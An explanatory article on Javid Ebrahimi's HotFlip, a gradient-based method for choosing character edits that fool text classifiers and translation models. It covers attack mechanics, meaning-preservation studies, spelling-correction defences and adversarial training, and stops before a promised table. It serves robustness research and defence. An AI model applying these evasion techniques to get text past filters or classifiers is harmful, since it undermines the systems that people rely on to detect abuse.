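# Javid Ebrahimi and HotFlip: gradient-based adversarial attacks on text models

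## Javid Ebrahimi and how HotFlip chooses a character to change

Javid Ebrahimi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and on the robustness of neural networks. He is the lead author of *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method of the same name for finding the few characters in a text whose replacement is most likely to make a neural network misclassify it. The final version (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Melbourne.

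Ebrahimi earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from the University of Tehran in 2008 and a master's from Tarbiat Modares University, also in Tehran, in 2012. Ebrahimi then completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Oregon in December 2018, advised by Daniel Lowd and Dejing Dou. By 2020 Ebrahimi was at Visa Research in Palo Alto, the affiliation given in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) and *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021). The latest dated affiliation is the University of Oregon again, in *MEE* (Pouran Ben Veyseh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022), which presents a dataset for extracting events from text in eight languages. Patent Leaderboard's *Javid Ebrahimi* lists three Visa patents, the last from June 2025, but a patent can be granted years after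 the work, so these don't show where Ebrahimi works now.

Ebrahimi's public record is technical. The csauthors.net bibliography *Javid Ebrahimi* lists 19 papers from 2012 to 2022, none of them about AI policy. Ebrahimi comes closest to a general statement about the dangers of AI in the opening of a doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), which observes that people have discussed the dangers of machine intelligence since the early days of the field, while "the dangers of machine stupidity are often disregarded". The examples are ordinary failures with serious consequences, such as a driverless car's mistake or a fraud that a detector misses. In another, Facebook's translation system confused two Arabic words that differed by one character and translated "Good morning" as "Murder them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

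### Why the methods for images do not carry over to text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, unlike the Facebook error, which was an accident. Spammers were already disguising their emails in the late 1990s, and the first research on the subject, including work by Lowd in 2005, dealt with simple spam filters. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers found that noise too faint for a person to see could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture.

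An attacker's method of finding such an input depends on what the attacker can see. A black-box attack can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs. A white-box attack can also read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and compute gradients from them. Most attackers do not have white-box access, but it is useful to researchers because white-box attacks come closer to the worst case. Ebrahimi treats the error that a white-box attack causes as an upper bound on the error that black-box attacks can cause.

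The gradient is what makes the difference. A model's loss, written $J$, is a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For a classifier of the kind HotFlip attacks, it is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the input, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that number goes up. For a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$,

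$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x).$$

Derivatives are easy to use on an image because its pixels hold brightness values. An attacker can change each value slightly in the direction of its derivative and still have an image.

An attacker can't change text by arbitrarily small amounts. A character-level model builds its representation of each word from the word's characters, and it receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character it is. With an alphabet of 80 characters, the letter "d" is 79 zeros and a 1. If the attacker adds a small multiple of the gradient, the vector might hold 0.97 in the slot for "d", 0.02 in the slot for "P" and other fractions elsewhere. No character has that vector, so although the gradient gives a direction in which the loss would rise, a small step in that direction doesn't produce text.

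### The estimate for a single flip

HotFlip considers only changes that produce a real character, and it uses the gradient to rank them instead of taking small steps in the gradient's direction.

Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at the same position is a flip. In one-hot terms it takes 1 away from the slot for $a$ and adds 1 to the slot for $b$, so the change is a vector $v$ with $-1$ in the first slot, $+1$ in the second and zeros everywhere else. Put this $v$ in place of $\delta$ in the formula above, and all but two terms of the product vanish:

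$$\nabla_x J \cdot v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

The gradient estimate of the change in loss is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one. The attacker computes this for every position and every possible replacement, and chooses the flip with the largest value.

A derivative exists even for a character that is not in the text because of how the network takes in characters. Each character has an embedding, a short list of learned numbers (25 in the classifier that HotFlip attacked). The network finds it by multiplying the character's one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings, and this multiplication involves every slot in the vector, including those that hold zero. Ebrahimi uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the multiplication. To get the derivative for character $b$ at a given position,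 he multiplies the embedding of $b$ entry by entry with the gradient at that position and sums the results. One backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, therefore yields a derivative for each character of the alphabet at each position.

In one example from the paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a news item about the Soweto township marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", which the classifier correctly labelled World with 57% confidence. This table uses that example to show the arithmetic, with invented gradients and only two replacement characters.

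| Position in "mood" | Derivative for the present character | Derivative for "P" | Estimate for a flip to "P" | Derivative for "t" | Estimate for a flip to "t" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (m) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 (o) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 (o) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 (d) | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The largest single derivative, 1.3, belongs to "P" at position 2. But the "o" that stands there already has a derivative of 0.9, so the swap gains only 0.4. At position 4 the "d" is holding the loss down slightly, and replacing it with "P" has an estimate of 1.2, the best in the table. The text now reads "mooP". (A flip from "d" to "t" would have made "moot", a real word, and HotFlip allows a change only if the new word is not in the vocabulary.)

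The flip to "mooP" is a real example, and it changed the classifier's answer from World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. The classifier's confidence before the flip corresponds to a loss of about 0.56. After the flip, World had at most 5% of the probability, so the exact loss, meaning the loss measured by running the model on the altered text, was at least 3.0.

The gradient estimate can differ from the exact change in loss. The formula is accurate for small steps, but a flip moves a one-hot vector all the way from one character to another, and the slope of the loss may change considerably over that distance.

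### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as sequences of flips. Inserting a "P" before the "d" of "mood" gives "mooPd", which changes position 4 from "d" to "P" and position 5 from padding, which fills the unused positions in a word, to "d". If more characters followed the "d", each would also move one place to the right and count as another flip. Deletion works the same way, with the characters moving left. The estimate for the edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

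Sums of this kind favour edits that change many positions, because a longer chain has more terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide by the length of the change vector. Each flip contributes one $-1$ and one $+1$, so a chain of $N$ flips has length $\sqrt{2N}$. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the flip from padding to "d" has an estimate of 0.4. The insertion then totals 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the plain flip. After division, the insertion scores 1.6/2 = 0.80 and the flip scores 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85, so the flip ranks higher. This adjustment may make little difference in practice, since Ebrahimi tried two ways of normalising in the dissertation and found that neither had much impact.

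### Searching for several changes

Even for a single change, HotFlip requires far less computation than trial and error. A text of 44 characters with an alphabet of 80 has 44 × 79 = 3,476 possible single flips. To find the exact loss for each, an attacker must run the model once per flip. HotFlip needs only one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and one backward pass, followed by subtraction and sorting.

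One flip is often not enough, and the same text has about 5.9 million possible pairs of flips. Trying them all is impractical, so the attacker has to build up a set of changes step by step.

The simplest way to choose several flips is a greedy search. It applies the flip estimated to raise the loss most, then runs the model to see whether its answer has changed. If not, it computes new gradients on the altered text, because the first flip changes the effect of the others, and chooses again. A greedy search can't undo an early choice. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping the best few partial solutions at each step and extending all of them. In the paper, a partial solution's score is the sum of the estimates for its flips, each computed on the text as it stood when that flip was made. In the dissertation, the score is instead the exact loss reached so far plus the estimate for the next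 flip, which keeps errors in the earlier estimates from accumulating.

With a beam of $b$ texts and a limit of $r$ changes, HotFlip needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that computes exact losses needs about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For the 44-character text, with a beam of 10 and four changes, HotFlip needs roughly 40 forward and 40 backward passes, while the exact search needs about 140,800 forward passes.

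### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG's News, a dataset of 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts in four equal classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). They attacked a character-level model called CharCNN-LSTM. Its first layers turn each word into a vector based on patterns in its characters, and a recurrent network then processes the word vectors in sequence and predicts a class. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters in a text.

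An attack in this experiment succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least a set level of confidence. At a level of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. It seldom came near its limit on character changes. At a level of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about two in a text of 44. Greedy search did worse, especially at higher confidence levels.

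Ebrahimi tested whether random typos would fool the classifier as well as HotFlip's chosen changes did. Making the same number of character changes at random succeeded on 2.7% of the texts at the 0.5 level. Running the beam search with random numbers in place of the gradients raised success only to 6.2%. The search procedure therefore contributes little by itself, and nearly all of the attack's strength comes from the gradients.

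When the attack could use any type of edit, about 80% of its edits were flips, and it used deletions twice as often as insertions. Ebrahimi also tested each type separately on sentences of up to 25 words. Flips alone made the classifier mislabel 99.39% of the texts it had originally labeled correctly, after 3.64 changes on average. Insertions alone succeeded on 82.92% and deletions alone on 79.26%, and both needed more changes. One likely reason is that a flip lets the attacker choose the new character. An insertion is a chain of flips in which the attacker chooses only the first character and the word's spelling determines the rest, while a deletion offers no choice of new character.

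Changing two characters in a short news item can be enough to change the model's classification because of how the model handles unfamiliar words. A word-level model maps every string it does not know to a single "unknown" entry, but a character-level model computes a vector for any string, and that vector can be close to the vector of an unrelated word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the model's representation were "moral", "Moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the closest five.

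### How good the estimate is

HotFlip gives up some accuracy for speed, and Ebrahimi's dissertation measures both. Ebrahimi ran two beam searches on the same sample of texts, one using exact losses and the other using gradient estimates. The texts averaged 44 characters and used an alphabet of 80 characters. The gradient search used a beam width of 10 and the exact search used 5, because the gradient estimates are less reliable. Both searches fooled the classifier on every text.

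| Changes needed | Exact search: share of texts | Exact search: average seconds | Gradient search: share of texts | Gradient search: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 | 34% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 | 29% | 0.93 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 | 37% | 2.7 |

The gradient search was about 90 times faster on average. With its beam cut to 5, it was 400 times faster but failed on a few texts. As the first row shows, exact search fooled the classifier with a single change in 59% of the texts and the gradient search in 34%, so for about a quarter of the sample, one flip would have been enough but the gradient search did not find it. On average, HotFlip used one more flip per text than exact search. That hardly matters to an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, but it makes HotFlip's count an overestimate for a researcher who wants to know the smallest change that breaks a model.

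Ebrahimi also compared the estimates directly with the exact changes in loss, this time with a model that translates German into English. For each test sentence, the procedure took the flip with the highest estimated increase in loss in every word, added up the estimates, and compared the total with the true increase. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the sentences in exactly the right order and 0 that they were no help in ordering them. The estimates also varied less than the true changes, as one would expect from a straight-line approximation to a curved function.

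A correlation of 0.61 is moderate, and it is only indirect evidence of how well HotFlip chooses flips. The attack has to rank thousands of single flips within one text, while this test ranks whole sentences, each with a flip in every word. Longer sentences have more terms in both totals, which could raise the correlation even if the estimate were no help in choosing between flips. The timing experiment is closer to how HotFlip is used. Both experiments suggest that the estimate is good enough to produce a short list of flips but too rough to reliably pick the best one.

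### Transfer to another model

All of these results depend on the attacker being able to read the model's parameters. Without that access, an attacker might train a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the altered texts also fool the real target. This often works with images. Ebrahimi tried it on AG's News by taking texts whose flips had fooled the CharCNN-LSTM and giving them to a different character-level model, CharCNN. CharCNN has no recurrent network and processes a text as one sequence of characters, without dividing it into words.

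The second model misclassified 9.07% of the texts in their clean form, 9.63% with the same number of random flips, and 12.20% with the transferred flips, all of which had fooled the first model. The transferred flips did more harm than random ones, but they raised the error rate on clean text by only about three percentage points. For this pair of models, the flips that HotFlip found were mostly specific to the network whose gradients were used to choose them. The result comes from a single pair of models on a single dataset, and two models with more in common might share more weaknesses.

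## Whether a changed text keeps its meaning

HotFlip's high success rate shows a weakness in the classifier only if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts. If an edit turned a World story into a Business story, a classifier that predicted Business would be right. This problem rarely comes up with images, because an attacker can make changes too faint to see. Readers can see a changed letter, so researchers who work on text have to decide what an attack must preserve.

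### Label, meaning and notice

Researchers have used three standards to judge changes to a text. A change preserves the label if a reader would give the text the same label. It preserves the meaning if a reader can still tell what the original said. It goes unnoticed if a reader wouldn't suspect that anyone had altered the text.

The change from "mood" to "mooP" meets two of these standards. A reader of "in a mooP of optimism" would still classify the story as World news and could easily infer the original word from the words around it. But the reader would also easily notice the capital letter at the end of the word.

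An example from Ebrahimi's dissertation does worse. A light news item about odd things for sale on eBay mentioned a "PC museum", which the attack turned into "P\museul". The correct label was Sci/Tech, and every annotator who read the altered item chose Business. "PC" was the main sign that the item was about technology, and an abbreviation of two letters can't lose one and stay readable. This change probably failed all three standards. (The missing space may be a typesetting slip, since "kept a ban" appears elsewhere in the dissertation as "kep\a ban".)

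A text can also keep its label but lose part of its meaning. In another altered item, a baseball player is due to have surgery "within the next \0 days". Readers would still label it Sports, but they couldn't tell whether the team had said 10 days or 20. They can usually guess a misspelled word from its remaining letters, but the rest of a number gives little clue to a missing digit.

How much each standard matters depends on what the attacker wants. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF. They know that someone has altered the file to get it past a filter, and they don't care as long as they can read it. Fake news, by contrast, has to look as if a person wrote it, according to *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). Some later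 attacks are designed to go unnoticed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions work by Boucher and colleagues, who exploit the way computers encode characters to make substitutions that a reader can't distinguish from the original.

### The argument from misspellings

HotFlip doesn't try to hide its changes. Ebrahimi's claim is that they leave the correct label alone, and the argument for it has four steps:

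1. People can read text that contains a few misspellings.
2. HotFlip accepts a character change only if the new word is not in the vocabulary, so a reader sees a misspelling and not a different word.
3. The reader therefore understands the text as before, and the correct label stays the same.
4. If the classifier changes its answer, the classifier is at fault.

For the first step, Ebrahimi cites Graham Rawlinson's 1976 research on reading and a well-known internet text that begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde". But this evidence concerns milder damage. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes the research as showing that people can understand words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. Jumbling also keeps all of a word's letters. HotFlip can replace any letter with any character,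 including the last letter of "mood" and the first letter of "Alps", which became "llps".

The second step depends on how complete the vocabulary is. One example in the HotFlip paper deletes the first letter of "ships" to leave "hips", a change that was presumably allowed because "hips" was missing from the vocabulary. A reader sees no misspelling to correct and can only notice that the word makes no sense in its sentence. The rule makes a change of meaning less likely but still possible, so the argument needs a test with real readers.

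### The test with crowd workers

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly picked 600 news items that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each of the four topics. They altered half of them with HotFlip, and the classifier got all 300 altered items wrong. At least three workers labelled each item.

The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on the same items, although the selection guaranteed both figures. Even so, the contrast is strong evidence that most of the altered texts kept their labels. The exact size of the workers' drop is less certain, because the clean and altered items were different news stories and one set may have been slightly harder to label. Ebrahimi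 and colleagues do not give a margin of error.

The dissertation looks at four altered items that every annotator got wrong. In each case they all chose the same wrong label. Ebrahimi attributes three of these to the stories themselves:

- An item about a trade dispute between the European Union and the United States was officially Business, but the annotators called it World.
- They also chose World for an item about a government blocking phone calls to Pacific islands, which was officially Sci/Tech.
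- They filed an item of "game news" under Sports, and its official label was Sci/Tech too.

The fourth was the "PC museum" item. Ebrahimi thought at least one annotator would very likely have chosen Sci/Tech if the phrase had been intact. That seems right, but the annotators never saw the intact version.

A reader can easily name a text's topic without understanding all of it. The item about surgery in "\0 days", for example, would still get the right label. The workers did not have to say what the original text had been or whether they thought someone had altered it. The test therefore supports the claim about labels, which is all Ebrahimi needs to show for news classification. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader statement that the changes "rarely alter the meaning of a sentence".

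### Why words are harder

HotFlip can also attack models that take whole words as input. A flip then replaces one word with another, and the attacker ranks the replacements with the same gradient estimate. The vocabulary rule can't ensure that the meaning is preserved here, because every replacement is a real word. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the correct answer from positive to negative, so a classifier that changes its answer accordingly has made no mistake.

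They therefore added three constraints for an attack on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative:

- The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The attacker can't replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself. Both kinds of change often produce bad grammar.

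With these constraints, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, equal to 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models.

One of the 41 comes from a negative review, which calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The attack changed "good" to "terrific", and the classifier's output changed to positive. The label should not have changed, because the review praises only the name, and does so to mock the film. If anything, "terrific" makes the sarcasm stronger. The meaning is slightly different, since a terrific name is better than a good one. But a reader would have no reason to suspect an edit, so this change does well on the standard that "mooP" fails. It also suggests that the classifier gives strongly positive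 words too much weight, whatever they refer to.

The constraints did not remove every bad substitution. Another published example is a review in which the actor Culkin "exudes" none of the charm that might hold an audience. The attack changed the verb to "infuses". The review is still negative, but the new sentence isn't good English.

### What critics found in other word attacks

Other researchers built attacks that replace words with synonyms and reported much higher success rates. Morris and colleagues suspected that many of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing. They tested two of these attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, but did not test HotFlip.

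Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the original and altered texts had the same meaning. The researchers proposed a minimum score of 4, which meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers then raised the similarity that TextFooler required between words and between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On one set of film reviews, it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

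*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) combines human ratings with a probabilistic analysis to estimate that 96% to 99% of the examples from four attacks do not preserve meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. The participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. They also judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer. For two of the attacks, they labelled only 55.4% of the texts correctly, which is close to guessing, but for four others their accuracy was not significantly lower than on the originals.

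These results support Ebrahimi and colleagues' caution about changing words. Their strict constraints limited them to a 2% success rate, and the later studies show that loosening such constraints to get more successes can change the meaning. The results do not apply to HotFlip's character changes. Morris and colleagues accept that misspellings preserve meaning as long as readers can correct them. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their study because they considered such attacks easy for people to notice and for spelling checkers to undo.

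### A stricter test for translation

The label standard is not enough for a translation system, because every word of the input can affect the correct output. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) criticise earlier attacks on translation, including Ebrahimi's, for avoiding the question of whether the input keeps its meaning. They ask that an attack preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy that of the translation.

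Their human judges rate each pair of sentences from 0 to 5. A pair scores 1 if the topic is the same but the meaning differs, and 4 if the meaning is essentially the same but some expressions are unnatural. A readable misspelling should therefore score 4. A changed text that scored 1 could still pass HotFlip's test with news topics, because the topic is the same.

Michel and colleagues also propose a score that needs no judges. Let $s_{src}$ be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1, and let $d_{tgt}$ be the proportion by which the translation's similarity to a reference translation falls. An attack succeeds if

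$$s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1,$$

which means that it has damaged the translation more than the source. To measure similarity they used chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters, because it agreed with their human judges better than the two alternatives they tried.

They then tested three versions of a gradient-based word substitution attack similar to HotFlip's. The attacker could replace a word with any other word in the first version, only with one of the ten words closest to it in embedding space in the second, and only with a misspelling outside the vocabulary in the third, usually made by swapping two inner letters. For example, the French "Pourquoi" ("why") became "construisant" ("building") in the first version and "Puorquoi" in the third. The table shows their results for one French-to-English model, with three words changed in each sentence.

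| Allowed replacement | Similarity of source | Fall in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten closest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspelling outside the vocabulary | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The misspellings damaged the translation almost as much as unrestricted word substitutions did, and they changed the source much less. Only the misspellings consistently scored above 1 across the models and languages tested. This gives some support to HotFlip's vocabulary rule, although Michel and colleagues did not test HotFlip's character attack. Part of the advantage may come from the use of chrF, which scores a swap of two letters higher than a synonym with a different spelling because the swap leaves most character sequences in place.

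### Correcting the spelling first

If readers can recover a misspelled word, a program might be able to do the same before the classifier sees the text. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser for this purpose. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters between them in no particular order, and uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. They trained it on film reviews filled with artificial typos.

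They tested the defence with BERT, a widely used language model, on telling positive reviews from negative ones. BERT scored 90.3% on clean text. A single character edit, chosen by trying the possibilities until one worked, lowered the score to 45.8%, and the best version of the defence raised it to 75%. In a small check, human readers' judgments matched the original sentiment for 48 of 50 attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unchanged ones.

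The defence works partly by recovering the meaning of damaged words and partly by discarding words it can't identify. The version that protected BERT best replaced every unidentified word with "a". Another version passed these words to a second recogniser trained on more text, which made it more accurate at recognising words but less effective at protecting BERT. Replacing unknown words with "a" loses information, but it also turns many different misspellings into the same input, which gives the attacker fewer options to try.

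Pruthi and colleagues allowed the attacker to edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, in line with the research on reading. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that real attackers have no reason to obey such limits. They built a character attack called Charmer, which needs no gradients. They used it against the recogniser and a second defence, by Jones and colleagues, which groups similar spellings. They began with five limits on the attacker and lifted them one at a time.

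| Limits on the attacker | Success against the recogniser | Success against grouped spellings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Without "lowercase English letters only" | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Without "leave the first letter alone" | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Without "leave the last letter alone" | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Without "edit each word only once" | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Without "leave short words alone" | 74.61% | 0.96% |

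With no limits, the attack succeeded on every text against both defences. HotFlip's own edits often break these limits. For example, "mooP" changes a last letter and uses a capital, and "P\museul" alters a two-letter word with a backslash.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that a single word may lose its meaning as long as the whole sentence keeps its meaning. But the limits were based on evidence about what people can read, so dropping them requires new evidence that readers still understand the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a language model to measure similarity and found it was high, at about 0.9 out of 1. That may not be enough, because an attack does not choose words at random. Ebrahimi noticed that HotFlip tends to change the most informative parts of a text, and in a short review the one word that becomes unreadable may be the word that expressed the opinion.

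## Attacks on machine translation and training against attacks

Ebrahimi turned from classifiers to translators partly because of the wrongful arrest that followed Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) gives the wrong output as "attack them" and points out that "fish bicycle" would have been a much less harmful mistake. A classifier with four topics can be wrong in only three ways, but a translator can produce almost any sentence, so an attacker may want to cause a particular error.

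They attacked systems that translate French, German and Czech into English and were trained on 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The systems build each source word from its characters, as the news classifier does, and output English in whole words. The attacker could flip, insert or delete characters, or swap two neighbouring ones, which counts as two flips. The rule against producing real words still applied, since changing the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, ought to put "nude" in the translation.

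### Three goals for an attacker

Ebrahimi and colleagues gave the attacker three possible goals, each with its own quantity to maximise. Here $x$ is the source text and $y$ is the correct translation.

- To lower the quality of the whole translation, the attacker maximises $J(x, y)$, the ordinary loss.
- To remove a chosen word $t$, the attacker maximises $J(x, y_t)$, the loss on that word alone, and ignores the rest of the sentence.
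- To replace $t$ with another word $t'$, the attacker maximises $-J(x, y_{t'})$, which makes $t'$ as probable as possible.

The three cases differ only in the loss function, so the same gradient estimate can rank the edits in each. Removing the word "not" could reverse the meaning, and removing a name could protect someone's privacy.

One German sentence introduces Dr. Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. Before the attack, the system had already mistranslated this as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". The attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", using one flip, one swap and one insertion, and the output became "a brick maker and a psychopath". The rest of the translation stayed the same, except that "wizard" became "brick". Ebrahimi suggests that damage to one source word often changes only one word of the translation because of attention, the part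 of the network that learns which source words matter for each output word.

An attack that replaces a word but turns the rest into gibberish has not really reached its goal. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues used BLEU, a score for the overlap between two translations. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{adv}$ the translation of the altered text, and $T_p$ the result of a perfect attack, which is $T$ with only the chosen word removed or replaced. The attack succeeds if

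$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha,$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes the test stricter. The division is there because even a perfect attack changes one word and so lowers the overlap with $T$. An attack that changed "feminist" to "ruin" and nothing else had a ratio of 1.00. One that removed "damn" but also disturbed the words around it had 0.52. Taken alone, the formula would pass an attack that changed nothing, since $T$ overlaps perfectly with itself, so it makes sense only for translations from which the chosen word has gone.

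### Random damage and chosen damage

For the first goal, gradients gave the attacker little advantage. Ebrahimi and colleagues made one edit in every word of the source. The French system scored about 37 BLEU on clean text, 4.27 after flips chosen with gradients, and 6.98 after random flips. With insertions the gap almost disappeared (4.74 against 4.85), and in German, random swaps did slightly more damage than those chosen with gradients. The comparison is crude, because editing every word leaves little translation quality however the edits are chosen, but the result fits what others had found.

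Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, had tested translation systems on errors that were not designed to fool a particular model. They collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, and generated artificial ones. Their character-level French system scored 42.54 on clean text. It scored 17.42 when real mistakes replaced about 40% of the words, 8.26 with one keyboard typo in each word, and 1.71 when they scrambled the letters of every word. Google Translate fell from 43.3 to 16.7 on the French text with real mistakes, and running that text through Google's spelling checker raised the score only to 21.4.

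The news classifier, by contrast, had withstood almost all random changes. Ebrahimi attributes the difference to the fact that a classifier produces a single answer, while a translation has many parts that can go wrong.

Gradients matter much more when the attacker wants to remove a particular word. This table compares edits chosen with gradients with random edits and counts changed characters only for attacks that removed the word.

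| Source language | Characters changed, gradient | Characters changed, random | Queries to the model, gradient | Queries to the model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The two attacks took about the same time to run, because the gradient attack also needs backward passes and sorting. The random attack was a weak baseline, though, because it picked edits without checking their effect. A black-box attack that tried several edits and kept the most damaging one would probably have come closer to the gradient attack's results.

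Replacing a word is even harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search and first tried to insert the system's second most likely word at that point. When they targeted the 100th most likely word instead, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. Successful attacks sometimes also damaged the source heavily. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise. The ratio for this attack was still a respectable 0.70, because the test measures only the output.

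### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process:

1. Take a small batch of training texts and run the model forwards and backwards on them.
2. Use the gradients to alter each text, but keep its correct label or translation.
3. Add the altered texts to the batch, and adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on all of it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new adversarial examples each time, because the model's weak points move as its parameters change.

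The attack has to be fast because it runs on every training text in each pass, and training the classifier could involve up to 25 passes. In Ebrahimi's timing experiment, HotFlip's beam search averaged about 1.3 seconds per text. At that speed, one pass through the 108,000 news items used for training, processed one at a time, would take about 39 hours. Exact search would take more than four months.

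Even HotFlip's beam search was too slow for training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the news classifier with a faster attack. This attack computed the gradients once and applied all the best flips together, changing up to 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions because these take longer to generate.

They compared this training with two alternatives. One, adapted from work by Miyato and colleagues, adds noise to the character embeddings, so the model trains on vectors that don't correspond to any real text. The other replaces characters at random. They then attacked each model with beam search, using only flips.

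| Training | Error on clean text | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random flips barely helped, which makes sense because random typos hardly affect the classifier anyway. Training on HotFlip's flips helped most, and the attacker then also needed more flips per text to succeed. The improvement on clean text is less certain. It amounts to about 47 of the 7,600 test items, and some of it could be luck because there is only one figure per method.

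The attack still works on 69.32% of texts after adversarial training, which is a serious weakness, and Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error "beyond an acceptable rate". They attribute it to training the classifier against a quick, one-step attack but testing it against beam search, which is stronger. The test of the defence against flips was therefore fairly demanding, but they did not test the trained classifier on insertions or deletions.

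### Training a translator

Belinkov and Bisk had already trained translation systems on a fixed set of noisy sentences. Each system learned to handle mainly the kinds of noise it had seen. A French system trained on keyboard slips scored 38.88 on text with the same kind of noise but 1.08 on scrambled words. Training on a mixture of scrambling, keyboard slips and real mistakes gave the best average score. Real mistakes were the hardest to imitate. In a sample of about 40 German mistakes, a third came from the way words sound and another third were missing letters.

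Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the fixed noise with a one-step gradient attack that made the best available edit in every word. They matched the proportions of flips, insertions, deletions and swaps to those in real mistakes. This training took three times as long as ordinary training, and it had to include clean sentences to keep a good score on clean text.

The table gives BLEU scores for French. The white-box column gives scores under the one-step gradient attack, and "random edits" are the same four kinds of edit made without gradients.

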